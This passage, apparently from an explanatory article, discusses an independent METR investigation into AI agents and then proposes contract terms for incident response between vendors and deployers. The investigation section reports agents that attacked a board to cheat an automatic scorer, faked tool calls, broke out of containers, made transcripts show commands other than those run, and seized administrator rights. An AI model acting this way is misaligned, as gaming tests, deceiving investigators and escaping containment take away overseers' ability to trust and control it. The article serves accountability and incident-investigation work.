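| Who took part? | About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Whether a small share of the activity came from other models |
| Why did they attack? | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it | How training had produced this behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope |
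| Were the transcripts accurate? | At least 96 contained faked tool calls, all apparently small tests | Whether subtler fakes had escaped notice |
| Was the board's record intact? | No agent appeared to have deleted or edited a message successfully | Whether agents altered it after they gained administrator rights |

The faked tool calls show that relying on an agent's session record is risky. Some agents broke out of their containers, the restricted environments they ran in, and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands. The transcript then showed one command while the computer ran another, which could have misled an investigator who had only the transcript.

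Agents had obtained administrator rights over the message store by 19 July. OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July, so METR cannot rule out tampering, though it thinks tampering is unlikely. Hourly copies to storage outside the agents' reach would have removed most of that doubt.

The investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol because no team could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Roughly 5% of the attackers were instances of the same model. The investigators found mistakes in its analysis, and its accounts of the agents' behaviour tended to be too charitable. They could not rule out deliberate deception. A model from another developer would have reduced this conflict of interest, but its work would have been just as hard to check.

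### Independence by invitation

METR took no payment for the work, and its report discloses the terms. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators admit that their wish to keep good relations with AI companies and avoid discouraging future invitations influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

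OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, and for providing more records when they asked, but it could have refused. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong proposed making access compulsory for incidents above a set severity. The model was the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence.

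That proposal addresses the main weakness of the investigation, which could not judge OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs because the agreed scope excluded both. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants fuller inquiries that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects these inquiries to take weeks or months.

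A company with a security agent can't give an investigator powers like the safety board's, but it can agree terms with the vendor before anything goes wrong. The contract could name an investigator acceptable to both sides, require the vendor to preserve records as soon as either side reports an incident, and let the investigator extend the period under review if the evidence points to earlier events. The vendor can reasonably withhold other customers' data and its own trade secrets, provided the investigator may state what kind of information is missing and whether it affects the conclusions.

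### Eighty-four days without notice

METR published its report 44 days after the last day it examined. Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, was notified of an incident after 84 days, almost twice as long. The access took place on 18 June 2026, and the agency received the notification on 10 September.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, uses the case to criticise ten incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes these as voluntary steps for developers whose agents break their operators' rules during training or evaluation. They include stopping the behaviour, confirming that it is contained and notifying government. Parnes objects that the practices leave out the organisations those agents affect. He co-founded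 a security company and is writing opinion, so his article is weak evidence about what caused the delay. But his objection is sound, because telling a government agency does not help a victim that has to cancel its own credentials.

Delay also destroys evidence. An organisation that deletes sign-in records after 90 days would have had six days left to save the records from 18 June. If it kept records for only 30 days, it would have lost them in July.

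### Dividing responsibility between vendor and deployer

When something goes wrong, the vendor can blame the customer's settings and the customer can blame the product. As a fair starting point, each party should answer for what it controlled and for what it knew but did not pass on. The following split is a proposal for a contract, not a statement of the law.

| Event | The vendor answers for | The deployer answers for | Evidence that helps settle it |
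|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong change | Defects, and unannounced changes to the model, instructions or tools | The rights it granted, the changes it approved and any use outside the instructions | The version in use and the approval record |
| Stolen credential | Credentials it stores, and product flaws that expose them | Credentials it stores, and how much each one can do | Storage and access records on both sides |
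| Missing log | Actions the product fails to record, and warning customers about known gaps | Switching logging on, keeping the records and testing them | A comparison with the affected system's own log |
| Late notification | The time between its first suspicion and its message to the deployer | The time between learning of the incident and telling regulators and affected people | Dated messages and tickets |

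Many events will involve failures by both the vendor and the deployer. Suppose the vendor changes the agent's rule for abandoned accounts without notice, and the agent disables the year-end account. The vendor caused the error, but the deployer should bear part of the cost because it let the agent disable accounts without approval and had not listed this account as critical.

Responsibility for the stolen credential depends only partly on where it was stolen. If a thief copies the blueprint credential from the company's shared folder, the company is responsible for leaving it there, but the vendor made the loss larger if its product forced all 20 agents to share one credential. The Trivy attack was the reverse, because the thieves entered through the supplier but found keys that many customers could have kept out of the scanner's reach.

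The vendor's duty to report missing logs should cover past gaps. Under a contract like this one, Microsoft would have had to tell customers which dates had incomplete Copilot log entries and which fields were missing.

Such a contract settles how the two companies share costs, but it does not remove their duties to other people. Under the GDPR, a person harmed by unlawful processing can claim full compensation from either company if both were involved and at fault, and the one that pays can then recover a share from the other. A large vendor may also refuse to negotiate with a company of 1,000 people. The company can still limit the agent's permissions, keep its own copies of the records and choose which duties to leave to the vendor's standard terms.

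The vendor's contract needs to define late notification in hours. The GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it, while a vendor processing data on the company's behalf must notify the company "without undue delay". A vendor could spend weeks on its own inquiry and argue that none of the delay was undue. The contract could require the vendor to send a short message listing the affected accounts and dates within 24 hours of its first credible suspicion, and to explain the breach later.
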